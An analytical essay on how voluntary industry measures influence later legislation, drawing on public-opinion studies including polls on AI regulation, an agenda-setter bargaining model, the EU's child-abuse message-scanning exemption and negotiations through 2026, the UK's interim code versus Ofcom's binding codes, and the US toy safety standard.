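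Public support becomes law only through institutions. The Swiss proposal on firms' conduct abroad won a majority of the national vote but failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons. In most countries the public does not vote on such laws, and legislators decide how much weight to give its views. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports a survey experiment with state legislators on private politics, in which citizens and activists seek change from companies directly. This is related to an industry's own programme but differs from it, because legislators can see from a boycott that people are angry, while an industry code may lead them to think that people no longer have reason to be angry.

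These experiments mostly ask how much people support a law whose terms the researchers have already fixed, which is their most serious limitation as evidence about statutes. The same 10-point drop in someone's support for a ban on neonicotinoids might mean that they now prefer an exemption for farmers, a longer phase-in or no law at all. Legislators spend much of their time negotiating these terms, and a bill that loses some support could still pass unchanged by a smaller margin.

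Researchers could come closer to testing how voluntary measures shape later laws by letting participants choose a law's terms. To test for anchoring in the home-battery example, they could tell only some participants about the code and its 72-hour deadline, then ask all of them what deadline a law should set.

In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) let people choose between terms for voluntary action, although they were not testing for anchoring. They showed 1,941 Swiss citizens five pairs of policies on either pesticides or the finance industry's contribution to climate change, and asked which policy in each pair they preferred. The policies combined voluntary action by firms with different kinds of state involvement. People favoured policies with transparency, monitoring and a provision for new legislation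 if voluntary action failed. Many people evidently see no contradiction between letting firms act first and being ready to legislate if they fall short.

In the same research, participants held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's outcome when firms and other outside groups had helped design it. This possible side effect matters because a legislature that expects less blame has less reason to step in when a voluntary scheme performs poorly, even if public support for a law has not fallen.

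### Surveys on artificial intelligence

Recent surveys on AI offer indirect evidence, suggesting that a voluntary measure would have to overcome widespread existing support for regulation. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), an August survey of American adults, 50% wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 21% wanted it somewhat more regulated. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative the pollsters set against them.

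The preference for government over companies is common but not universal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged AI regulation proposals with randomly varied features. On average, people preferred public to private authority and safety to innovation. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

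Strong support at the outset does not guarantee that opinion will hold, as the Audubon results show.

An AI company's safety commitments might lower support for a law by making people trust the company. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives some correlational evidence for this. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of strong regulation, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore matter mainly because it makes the technology seem safer. It is also possible that people trust AI companies more because they already see little danger in AI. In the seven-country research, trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for regulation.

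Experimental evidence shows that good news about AI can reduce support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. The messages reduced these participants' support for regulation and increased their support for government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. But the messages described the technology's effects, whereas a company's promise about its own conduct also requires people to believe the company.

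AI companies may find it difficult to convince the public that their voluntary commitments are credible. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 American adults, in which only 9.1% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were primarily designed to protect the public. If credibility matters as much for AI as it did in the Swiss referendum, the companies' voluntary commitments would do little to weaken public support for a law. Officials who deal with the companies directly might be easier to persuade.

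## How existing voluntary practice becomes the starting point for negotiating a law

A voluntary measure can change a law even if nobody changes their mind about what the law should require. Legislators usually choose between a particular bill and whatever will apply if it fails. That alternative is the starting point, which political scientists call the reversion point. When firms improve their conduct before the vote, the alternative becomes more acceptable, and a bill that would have passed may no longer have enough support.

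### The agenda-setter model

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out this logic for public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose a school board asks voters to approve a budget, and spending will drop to a fixed lower level if they refuse. Voters can accept or reject the budget but can't amend it. A board that wants to spend a lot can therefore ask for more than most voters would choose, as long as they would dislike the fallback at least as much as the proposed budget. A lower fallback lets the board win approval for a larger budget.

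The same reasoning works for regulation. Let strictness run from 0 to 100. The legislator with the deciding vote wants a law of 50, and a committee chair, who alone can put a bill to the vote, wants 90. The deciding legislator minds a law that is too strict exactly as much as one that is equally too lax, and votes yes when indifferent. If *s* is the starting point, a law *L* passes when

|*L* − 50| ≤ |*s* − 50|

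If firms' practice stands at 10, it is 40 away from the legislator's preferred level of 50. A law of 90 is also 40 away, so it passes and the chair gets everything they want. If a voluntary measure raises practice to 30, the gap shrinks to 20, and the strictest law that can pass is 70. For any starting point *s* below 50, the strictest law that can pass is 100 − *s*, so each unit by which firms voluntarily raise their practice can make the law one unit weaker.

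The table works through several starting points. Its last column replaces the chair with one who is friendly to industry and wants only 20.

| Practice before the vote | Laws the deciding legislator accepts | Result if the chair wants 90 | Result if the chair wants 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 20 |
| 10 or 30, with even chances | 20 to 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 50 |

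In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms that volunteered too little to stop a law ended up cutting more pollution in total. Here they end up doing less, 70 instead of 90, because the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model uses a bad starting point to push the law beyond what the deciding legislator wants, and the voluntary measure removes some of that leverage. The resulting law is weaker but closer to what the deciding legislator prefers. If that legislator represents the public well, the public may have no reason to regret the weaker law.

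The result also depends on one person controlling what comes to a vote. If the deciding legislator could amend the bill freely, the law would be 50 whether firms had started at 10 or at 30.

### Measures that firms might abandon

So far we have assumed that the voluntary measure will last. Suppose instead that firms have an even chance of dropping it, so that without a law, practice will be either 30 or 10. The deciding legislator, who prefers 50, then expects practice to be (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 away from that level on average. This is as bad for the legislator as a certain starting point of 20, so a law as strict as 80 can pass. More generally, if firms drop the measure with probability *q*, the strictest law that can pass is 70 + 20*q*.

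Averaging the distances assumes that the legislator is neutral about risk. A risk-averse legislator would accept a slightly stricter law, about 82 if their dislike of an outcome grows with the square of the distance.

As in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a measure that firms can easily drop has less effect unless people overestimate how long it will last. For example, AI developers can revise their safety commitments whenever they like, so a legislator who treated those commitments as permanent would demand too little.

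### A proposer on industry's side

When the chair wants 20, the same voluntary measure makes the law stricter. If practice is at 10, the chair proposes 20 and the deciding legislator accepts it as an improvement. If practice is at 30, the legislator would reject 20 as weaker than current practice, so the chair's best options are to write current practice into law or propose nothing.

Industry then has a reason to volunteer only when the chair is hostile. Moving from 10 to 30 spares firms 20 units of regulation if the chair wants 90, but adds 10 if the chair wants 20. This fits Lyon's observation that American industries regulate themselves when the threat of law is strong. An unreliable measure also gives the public nothing extra under a friendly chair, who still gets 20 if the measure has an even chance of surviving.

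A statute that merely copied the practice of 30 would look like a clear case of anchoring. It would change firms' conduct little at first but matter later, because firms could no longer drop the measure.

### An exemption that lets firms scan messages

In a school budget vote, the starting point is a written figure. In most industries, nobody can say exactly what firms would do if a bill failed. The starting point for EU rules on detecting child sexual abuse material in private messages is less exact than a budget figure but clearer than in most industries, because the voluntary practice depends on a legal permission with an expiry date.

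Some webmail and messaging services voluntarily search for this material. Hash matching compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of images that specialists have verified as abuse. Other software looks for abuse images that nobody has identified before, or for patterns in text that suggest an adult is grooming a child.

Until December 2020 only the EU's general data protection law governed this scanning. A new definition of electronic communications services then brought webmail and messaging under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages. In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning to continue while legislators worked on a permanent law, and in 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. This history comes from the recitals to the latest exemption (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation of the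 European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

The practice is thus older than the rule that restricted it. The recitals state that the earlier use of scanning technology cannot by itself justify limiting the confidentiality of messages. Existing practice gets no special legal weight, though it may still influence negotiations.

Few companies took part. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a report for the German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org, names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan under the exemption. Several of these handle enormous numbers of messages, so even a few firms can do a great deal of scanning.

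### Three institutions, three permanent laws

The European Commission proposed the permanent law on 11 May 2022. It would let authorities issue detection orders requiring a service to search its users' content, including end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. To search those messages, a service would have to use client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before the device encrypts it.

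The Commission only proposes a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must both agree to the text, and they usually settle it with the Commission in three-way meetings called trilogues. Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary of official and leaked documents by the community site anoni.net, Parliament wanted each order to be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time and used only as a last resort.

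The Council took two years longer. On 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a position that left out mandatory scanning and would permanently allow services to scan voluntarily. Critics doubted that scanning would remain a free choice. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the journalist Ken Macon, who argued that the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they agreed to scan.

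The positions differ on more than one of the parts that make up a law:

| | Must a service scan? | Whose messages? | What may it look for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exemption | No | Any user's | Known and new material, and grooming |
| Commission, 2022 | Yes, when ordered | Any user of the service | Known and new material, and grooming |
| Parliament, in the 2026 talks | Yes, when ordered | Suspects' only | Known material |
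| Council, in the 2026 talks | No | Any user's | Most governments want new as well as known material |

Parliament's version has the stronger duty but would permit much less scanning. Calling either version "stricter" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies whether it is strict on the companies or protective of their users. The Council's version is much closer to the exemption in both the kind of duty and the range of people it affects.

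### The exemption lapses and returns

Trilogues on the permanent law began in December 2025. The exemption was due to end in April, so on 19 December the Commission proposed extending it unchanged for two years.

On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension. According to its press release *Child sexual abuse online*, the exemption would have run only to 3 August 2027 and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. Services could have looked only for material already identified as abuse or flagged by a user or a recognised organisation, and only among users or groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a link to it.

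Talks with the Council collapsed on 16 March. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that the governments were willing to compromise on how long the exemption lasted but not on how much data it covered. The Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, said most governments thought Parliament's changes would have made the measure ineffective. On 26 March members of Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to a second European Parliament release titled *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

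The simple model does not easily explain the Council's refusal, because a government that wanted as much lawful scanning as possible should have preferred a narrow exemption to none. Perhaps governments thought the narrow version was useless, or expected to revive the broad one soon. They may also have feared that a narrow temporary text would become the benchmark for the permanent law. It is speculation that they had this motive in March, but France came close to stating it in July.

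On 4 April, without waiting for a new permission, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning. Manaud, in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*, reports that the Commission declined to comment on whether this was legal. The Commission added that protecting children should not depend on companies' "autonomous business decisions" and called for binding rules.

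In June, Parliament told national leaders that work on the exemption had to advance without delay. On 2 July, the Council adopted a position that reproduced the old rules, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026). The position was not retroactive, so it would not legalise scanning done during the gap.

This brought the exemption to a second reading, where the Council's text would stand unless an absolute majority of all members, currently 360, voted to reject or amend it. In March, the extension had needed more votes for it than against. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reports that on 9 July 314 members voted against the text and 276 in favour, with 17 abstentions. Opposition was almost the same size as in March, but this time it failed because it fell short of 360 votes.

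Romer and Rosenthal's point fits this vote better than it fits the permanent law. Failure to reach a majority had meant no exemption in March, but in July it meant an exemption on the Council's terms. Members could still make amendments, and the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that they voted to exclude any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied".

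The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, and the exemption now runs to 3 April 2028. France consented so that reports of abuse could resume, but it objected to the encryption clause. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), it called for a clear distinction between this text and the permanent law, probably because it saw a risk that the temporary wording would carry over.

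### Bargaining when both sides have a veto

Parliament and the Council can each block the permanent law, so no single proposer controls it. The starting point still matters because each will accept only a deal it considers at least as good as no deal.

Suppose the amount of lawful scanning can range from 0 to 100, and Parliament wants 20, the Council wants 70, and the exemption allows 60. These numbers are invented and don't reflect whether scanning is compulsory. As before, each side cares only about how far the outcome is, on average, from what it wants.

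| If the talks fail | Most that Parliament accepts | Least that the Council accepts | Deals open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption ends (0) | 40 | 0 | 0 to 40 |
| It has an even chance of ending or continuing | 50 | 30 | 30 to 50 |
| The exemption continues (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 only |

If the exemption is certain to end, both sides would rather have 20 than anything lower, so a deal should fall between 20 and 40. If it is certain to continue, the Council has no reason to accept less than 60 and Parliament has no reason to accept more, so the only possible law would make the exemption permanent.

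Uncertainty leaves room for a compromise because each side has something to fear. One possible outcome is below what Parliament wants and the other is above it, so the two can no longer be averaged into a single starting point, as they were earlier.

By this reasoning, the lapse in April helped Parliament and the renewal in July helped the Council. The renewed exemption expires in 2028, which keeps some pressure on governments, but they have already revived it once.

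An unconfirmed report suggests that some governments are comfortable enough with the voluntary regime to consider walking away from negotiations on a permanent law. *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish blog that opposes scanning, cites an unnamed source in Brussels who said the Council was discussing whether to abandon that law if the present voluntary regime could become permanent instead.

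The companies' pledge complicates Parliament's position. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, considered the scanning illegal from April at the latest and noted that companies carried on anyway. If companies scan whether or not the law permits it, letting an exemption lapse does not stop the scanning unless regulators enforce the ban. Parliament would then have less to gain from holding out, and the companies' conduct would have weakened its main source of leverage.

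The numbers also don't account for trades between different parts of the law. Parliament wants compulsory orders, and the Council wants broad voluntary scanning. Reuter reported on 2 December that negotiators were considering a package that combined an extension of voluntary scanning with broader detection orders.

### How far the exemption has anchored the talks

Negotiators aim to finish the permanent law at a trilogue on 8 December 2026. Important points were still open on 2 December, when member states' ambassadors met to discuss their mandate. No law had been agreed as of 5 December, so any anchoring by existing voluntary practice is so far in the negotiating positions.

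Some of the best evidence that voluntary practice becomes the starting point for negotiating a law comes from the trilogue of 29 September. Ireland, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed making voluntary scanning permanent in an adapted form. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) draws on a Council document showing that governments did not want detections to fall below the number that voluntary scanning currently achieves. They worried that searching only individual suspects would reduce detections.

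Here the voluntary practice is the standard for judging the permanent law. If the EU had never passed an exemption, there would have been no lawful current level of detection to protect, and governments would have had to defend broad scanning on other grounds, perhaps successfully. A government that already wanted broad scanning could have cited the detection figures simply because they supported its case.

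The timing of the Council's change of position is weaker evidence for anchoring. The exemption was in force from the day the Commission made its proposal until April 2026, yet governments spent three and a half years on mandatory scanning before they gave it up. Something other than the exemption must have defeated the obligation, although the exemption may have determined what governments chose next. A regime already running, with companies willing to use it, was an easy fallback.

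Opposition to scanning encrypted messages is the main rival explanation. Parliament rejected such scanning in 2023, and governments did the same after years of argument. By late May 2026 the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, as Meister reported from leaked documents.

This opposition explains the limit on encrypted messages very well. It explains less well why governments dropped the obligation for unencrypted ones, because Parliament also objected to reading encrypted messages and still wanted compulsory orders elsewhere. Some governments may have seen any obligation as a first step towards weakening encryption and refused to support a text that contained one. If so, the dispute over encryption also explains much of the shift to voluntary scanning.

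Governments had practical objections too. Meister quotes their "clear doubts" about compulsory scanning of suspects' accounts, since police can already demand a suspect's data from a provider and examine it themselves. Governments also disagreed with each other, which favoured a text that obliged nobody. France and Hungary wanted voluntary detection to cover as much as possible, while Italy, Poland and Austria criticised any scanning by providers.

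Legal caution explains the choice less well. The Council's own lawyers considered scanning private communications without suspicion unlawful, and they objected to the voluntary version too because it was still a general search. If governments had mainly been following this advice, they would have moved towards Parliament's targeted searches.

If the permanent law also excludes encrypted messages, that will not be evidence that the July exemption anchored it. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the exclusion for the permanent law several weeks before Parliament added it to the exemption. The exclusion in both texts came from a position Parliament had held since 2023.

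The exclusion may not survive in any case. According to Reuter, a document that leaked on 1 December shows the Irish presidency proposing to delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning. The protection is evidently still negotiable in the permanent law, even though the exemption includes it.

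The exemption has probably anchored the Council's position on whose messages services may search and, to some extent, on whether scanning is mandatory or voluntary. There is little sign that it shaped the treatment of encryption. It has influenced Parliament less. According to a Council record from July, as summarised by anoni.net, Parliament could accept voluntary searches alongside detection orders, but only if they targeted specific people and came with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, found that Parliament's negotiators were still insisting in late November that searches target individuals, have a judge's permission and cover only known material. The Council presidency considered bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, though it denied having contacted those leaders.

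### Whether the exemption helped or distorted the permanent law

Child-protection groups see the exemption as a temporary measure that kept children safer while legislators argued. According to its recitals, voluntary scanning helps identify and rescue victims. When Parliament let the exemption expire, Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned. A coalition of 247 children's rights organisations condemned the resulting gap as irresponsible.

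On this view, the exemption also helped the permanent law by showing that the technology works. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats abuse imagery, argued in November 2025 that tools for matching known images were effective, already in use and protective of privacy. A coalition of child rights advocates wanted the permanent law to allow voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. It argued that limiting detection to known images and identified suspects would take away tools that companies already use to find victims nobody has reported.

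Some of the strongest supporters of scanning are also dissatisfied with leaving it voluntary. The Commission's complaint about business decisions also applies to a permanent exemption, since a company could still stop scanning whenever it liked. According to the anoni.net summary of leaked minutes, a Commission representative said legal uncertainty had kept some providers from searching at scale across the EU. A permanent exemption would remove that uncertainty but still not require any provider to scan. For anyone who wanted the Commission's original obligation, the exemption may have distorted the law by making a weaker duty seem sufficient.

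Privacy advocates believe it distorted the law in the opposite direction, by turning an exception to the confidentiality of messages into the norm. Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against scanning, objected in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* that the July renewal passed even though most of those voting opposed it. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), Breyer also publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors met on 2 December.

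They object that a company's consent cannot replace the user's. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argued that mass surveillance remains incompatible with the rule of law even when providers carry it out voluntarily. The association wants any search of private messages to require concrete suspicion and a judge's order. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, expects the courts to strike down any text that allows mass surveillance. If she is right, a permanent law built on the exemption could fail to provide the stable legal basis that child-protection groups want.

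Privacy advocates also dislike how the exemption has shaped what counts as a compromise. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called the package of voluntary scanning and additional orders ridiculous, because the dispute was over whether to use mass surveillance or targeted measures. Without the exemption, the Council would have had to win broad scanning as a concession, but now governments can present keeping the exemption as moderation. France instead took the Commission's 2022 proposal as its starting point when it described giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament. Each side gains by choosing the starting point that makes its own concessions look largest.

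Data reported under the current exemption could in principle have settled part of this dispute. Providers must report each year on how much data they process, how many cases they find and how often their tools are wrong. Member states must report how many children they identify and how many offenders they convict. But a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft pointed out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning does not clearly show whether mass scanning is proportionate. After five years, the EU has learned that companies can scan at scale, but not whether the benefits justify searching everyone's unencrypted messages. Child-protection groups can reply that the benefit to an identified victim is clear without a calculation.

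The exemption may also have slowed the permanent law by reducing the pressure to finish it. Scanning was lawful throughout the longest wait, the two years between Parliament's position and the Council's, so no government faced an immediate gap. But governments were also deeply divided over encryption then, which would have delayed them anyway. The lapse in 2026 allows a small comparison, since negotiators reached their provisional agreement on encrypted content while there was no exemption and kept meeting after it returned. Ireland's wish to finish before its presidency ends in December seems to have affected the pace at least as much as the lapse did, particularly if, as Alexandersson's source claimed, Lithuania plans to spend no effort on the law when it takes over in January.

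## How the wording of voluntary codes passes into binding rules

A voluntary code can also influence a law through its text. Writing a rule from scratch is slow because drafters must define every term and check each definition with the firms that will have to follow the rule. An established code has already been through this process. Firms may also have built software, test equipment or staff procedures around its exact requirements. A rule with the same aim but different terms could force them to rebuild these, so they have a reason to lobby for the wording they know.

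Drafters can copy a code's words, or keep its structure and write new text to fill it. They can also adopt the code by reference, which means the law names the code and makes it compulsory without reprinting it. If the law refers to the code as revised from time to time, the code's owner can keep changing what the law requires, whereas later revisions don't affect a law that names one dated edition.

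### Eleven principles copied word for word

In July 2019, ministers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States met representatives of Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter in London. According to the US Department of Justice, the governments then drew up the Voluntary Principles on online child abuse, with advice from the companies and outside experts. They launched the eleven principles in March 2020. By the second anniversary, sixteen companies had endorsed them, according to the Five Country Ministerial.

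The UK government followed with its interim code in December 2020, repeating all eleven principles word for word and adding a twelfth, on user reports and complaints. It also added aims and examples of good practice under every principle except the eleventh, on publishing data. Companies "should take reasonable steps" towards the aims, and the examples were usually introduced as steps that companies "may wish" to take. A companion code dealt with terrorist content.

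The Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar division. Its provisions titled *Codes of practice about duties* require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue one code on terrorism, another on child sexual exploitation and abuse, and at least one more for other duties. The government's Online Harms White Paper of 2019 had already set out plans for both the interim codes and the full ones. The planned law therefore shaped the interim codes, although the Act appears to copy their structure.

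### What happened to each measure

Ofcom's first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025. Each measure in the *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) states which services it applies to and what the provider should do. A separate code covers search engines. The table compares these codes with the interim code.

| Subject | Interim code, 2020 | Ofcom's first codes, 2025 | Outcome by November 2026 |
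|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Find them using shared lists and block them where possible | Hash and link matching, for large or high-risk services | Carried over with a stricter duty but narrower coverage, which Ofcom is now widening |
| New abuse images | Use tools that can recognise them | No detection measure | Dropped, then restored in a draft code |
| Grooming | Limit adults' approaches to children, and detect grooming from language and behaviour | Protective default settings and advice for children | First half carried over, detection dropped |
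| Livestreams | Detect abuse and stop the stream | No specific measure | Dropped; Ofcom proposed different protections in 2025 |
| Search | Keep abuse out of results and suggestions | Remove known links, warn users, and let them report suggestions | Mostly carried over, with a weaker rule on suggestions |
| Transparency reports | Publish or share data regularly | No measure | Moved into the Act itself, for fewer firms |
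| Complaints | Clear reporting routes and appeals | Detailed measures, many for every service | Carried over and made stricter |

Some of these outcomes differ between services, as the rules on known abuse images show. The interim code applied to companies of every size. Ofcom recommends hash matching, which detects known images, for large services (those with more than 7 million monthly UK users) if they have a medium or high risk of hosting abuse images. It recommends hash matching for smaller services only if their risk is high and they either have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or store and share files. A small forum that the government encouraged to use hash lists in 2020 may therefore fall outside the recommendation now, while a legal duty supports the recommendation for a large platform.

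New images are harder to find because no list contains them. The interim code acknowledged that the technology for this was less advanced, and it made a similar remark about detecting grooming. Ofcom at first left out detection of both. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) notes that the only automated detection in its first code for user-to-user services was the matching of known images and links. The Act also limits when Ofcom may recommend such technology, a constraint that did not apply to the interim code.

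For grooming, Ofcom kept the part of the interim code that relies on service design. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* mentions, for example, that children should not appear in lists of people users might want to add to their network. The interim code had encouraged companies to find out how old their users were, but Ofcom's first code applied this measure only to services that already had some means of telling.

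The first code for user-to-user services had no measure specifically on livestreaming. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed, as DIGIT reported, that services should stop people from commenting on, sending gifts to or recording children's livestreams. The interim code had focused on spotting and interrupting abuse in a stream. TikTok had already gone further than either approach. It raised its minimum age for broadcasting live from 16 to 18 in 2022, according to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*.

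Ofcom's code contains no measure on transparency reports because Parliament put that duty in the Act, which lets Ofcom demand annual reports from certain categories of service. Comparing only the codes would miss that duty. Parliament also turned the interim code's encouragement to report abuse to the authorities into a statutory duty to report it to the National Crime Agency.

### Little sign that Ofcom worked from the interim code

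The government promised in 2020 to work with the future regulator so that companies' experience of the interim code could inform the binding ones, but there is little evidence that this happened. The introduction to Ofcom's code explains the code's purpose entirely by reference to the Act and does not mention the interim code. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that some measures push the whole industry to improve, while others codify what some providers already do and push other high-risk providers to follow.

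This credits existing practice, which was older than the interim code. American technology companies referred 69 million abuse images and videos to the US clearing house in 2019. If Britain had never published the interim code, Ofcom would very probably still have recommended hash matching, because large firms were already using it and the evidence for it was good. In the notation used earlier, *L₀* was already close to *V*.

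Ofcom's omissions also suggest that it worked from established practice rather than from the interim code's text. The code had separate principles for known images, new images, grooming and livestreams. A regulator adapting that text would probably have kept at least a weak measure for each. Ofcom instead kept the well-established practices and postponed most of the rest.

Only Britain added the complaints principle, and it passed into the Act almost unchanged, so it looks like the best evidence that the interim code influenced the law. But officials were trying to fit the code to the planned Act, and the principle may simply have previewed a duty that ministers had already decided on.

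### Why vague wording did not survive

The legal effect of Ofcom's codes also made the interim code's wording hard to reuse. Under section 49 of the Act, a provider that takes the measures recommended for a duty counts as complying with that duty. Lawyers call this a safe harbour, and American law on children's online privacy has a version for codes that industry groups write. A provider may choose other measures, but it must record them, explain how they meet the duty, and have particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. Taylor Wessing's *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice now enforceable* (2025) concluded that following the codes would be the easiest route for the vast majority of services.

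The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* explains that ignoring a code does not in itself create liability, but that courts and Ofcom must take relevant provisions into account.

A firm can rely on a safe harbour only if it can tell whether it qualifies. The Online Safety Act therefore requires measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. "Take reasonable steps" would not meet that requirement, although it was good wording for a document meant to encourage people. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that the Children's Commissioner for England was disappointed that Ofcom's children's code read like a technical document for companies. Smith, a lawyer and a critic of the Act, replies that such a code is meant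 to tell companies what they have to do.

### A minimum that becomes a maximum

Clear rules also let a firm see which voluntary measures it can drop. For example, a messaging service might have started using a tool to detect grooming language in 2021, as the interim code encouraged. From March 2025 it could switch the tool off and still count as complying, provided it took every measure that Ofcom recommended for a service of its type.

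Respondents to Ofcom's consultations, including Airbnb and charities such as the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), warned that providers would have no incentive to go beyond the codes and might withdraw existing protections. A few companies told Ofcom that they were already taking steps with no equivalent in its proposals, so some protections could be withdrawn. The warnings were predictions made before the codes took effect, and they do not show that any firm has cut back. In a House of Lords debate in October 2025, a peer repeated the criticism, describing the codes as "a ceiling, not a floor" (Parallel Parliament, *Motion to Regret*, 2025).

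The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, argued in its *Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis* that the problem arose because Ofcom had listed specific steps instead of describing outcomes, and the safe harbour then removed any reason to do more. It wanted Ofcom to add a measure requiring every provider to address all the risks in its own risk assessment. I think this would have closed much of the gap, but firms could no longer have been sure that they had done enough.

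Ofcom defended the codes by saying it would build them up over time. Parliament had given it 18 months to produce the first ones, so it included the measures for which it already had evidence and left others for a later consultation. A government minister also called the codes a starting point, according to Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice Debate* (2025). In *Holes not fixed*, the campaign group 5Rights Foundation accused Ofcom of broadly dismissing concerns that firms would roll back their protections.

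### The 2026 amendments

Ofcom has since raised the ceiling several times. In May 2026 it decided that certain services should use hash matching against intimate images shared without consent, and in June it added protocols for crises. The largest package came on 16 November. Under Ofcom's *Additional Safety Measures* (2026), certain providers should:

- detect abuse images that nobody has identified before;
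- use hash matching for known abuse images on a wider range of services, including pornography sites;
- ban users who share child sexual exploitation and abuse content;
- use highly effective age checks to decide who gets the protections against grooming, unless they protect every user.

The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* credits the charity's own evidence with shaping the new rules.

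Much of this list was in the interim code. The 2020 text encouraged companies to look for new images, close the accounts of those involved in abuse and understand the age of their users. Six years later, binding rules are moving closer to that text. The code seems to have anticipated these rules more than it caused them, since the problem has not changed and only a few remedies are available. Slow anchoring would also fit the dates, but it is a less likely explanation.

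Ofcom's summary of its November decisions does not include its 2025 proposal that services use technology to detect grooming, and it does not mention livestreams. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a broader range of harms.

The delay matters to the argument about ceilings. Ofcom consulted on most of the package in June 2025. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament, sets out a 40-day period in which either House can object, followed by 21 days between issue and entry into force. The changes therefore cannot apply before mid-January 2027, or later still if the 40 days exclude Parliament's Christmas break. Even the intimate-image measure, which Ofcom fast-tracked, took more than a year from consultation to effect, and Ofcom (2026) was still warning firms in September that they had weeks left to prepare. The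 critics are right about what the codes require on any given day, and Ofcom is right that the requirements increase over time, but a firm that does only the minimum can stay well behind best practice for a year or two at a time.

### The American toy standard

The US Congress took a much more direct route with toys. ASTM International, a private standards body, first published its toy safety standard, F963, in 1986. Toy makers had a large part in writing it, on a committee with retailers, test laboratories and consumer representatives. The standard sets physical requirements and tests for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, cords and magnets.

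In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint or loose magnets. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law in August 2008. Under Section 106, the 2007 edition of ASTM F963, until then a voluntary toy safety standard, became a mandatory federal standard 180 days later, except for its section on flammability and a few other provisions.

The statute names F963, a voluntary toy standard, as its source. Without F963, Congress would probably have told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to write a standard, which would have taken years. The voluntary text was almost certainly the starting point for the law's requirements on most mechanical hazards. It is less clear whether it weakened them. The Commission might eventually have written a tougher standard, but children would have gone without a binding one in the meantime.

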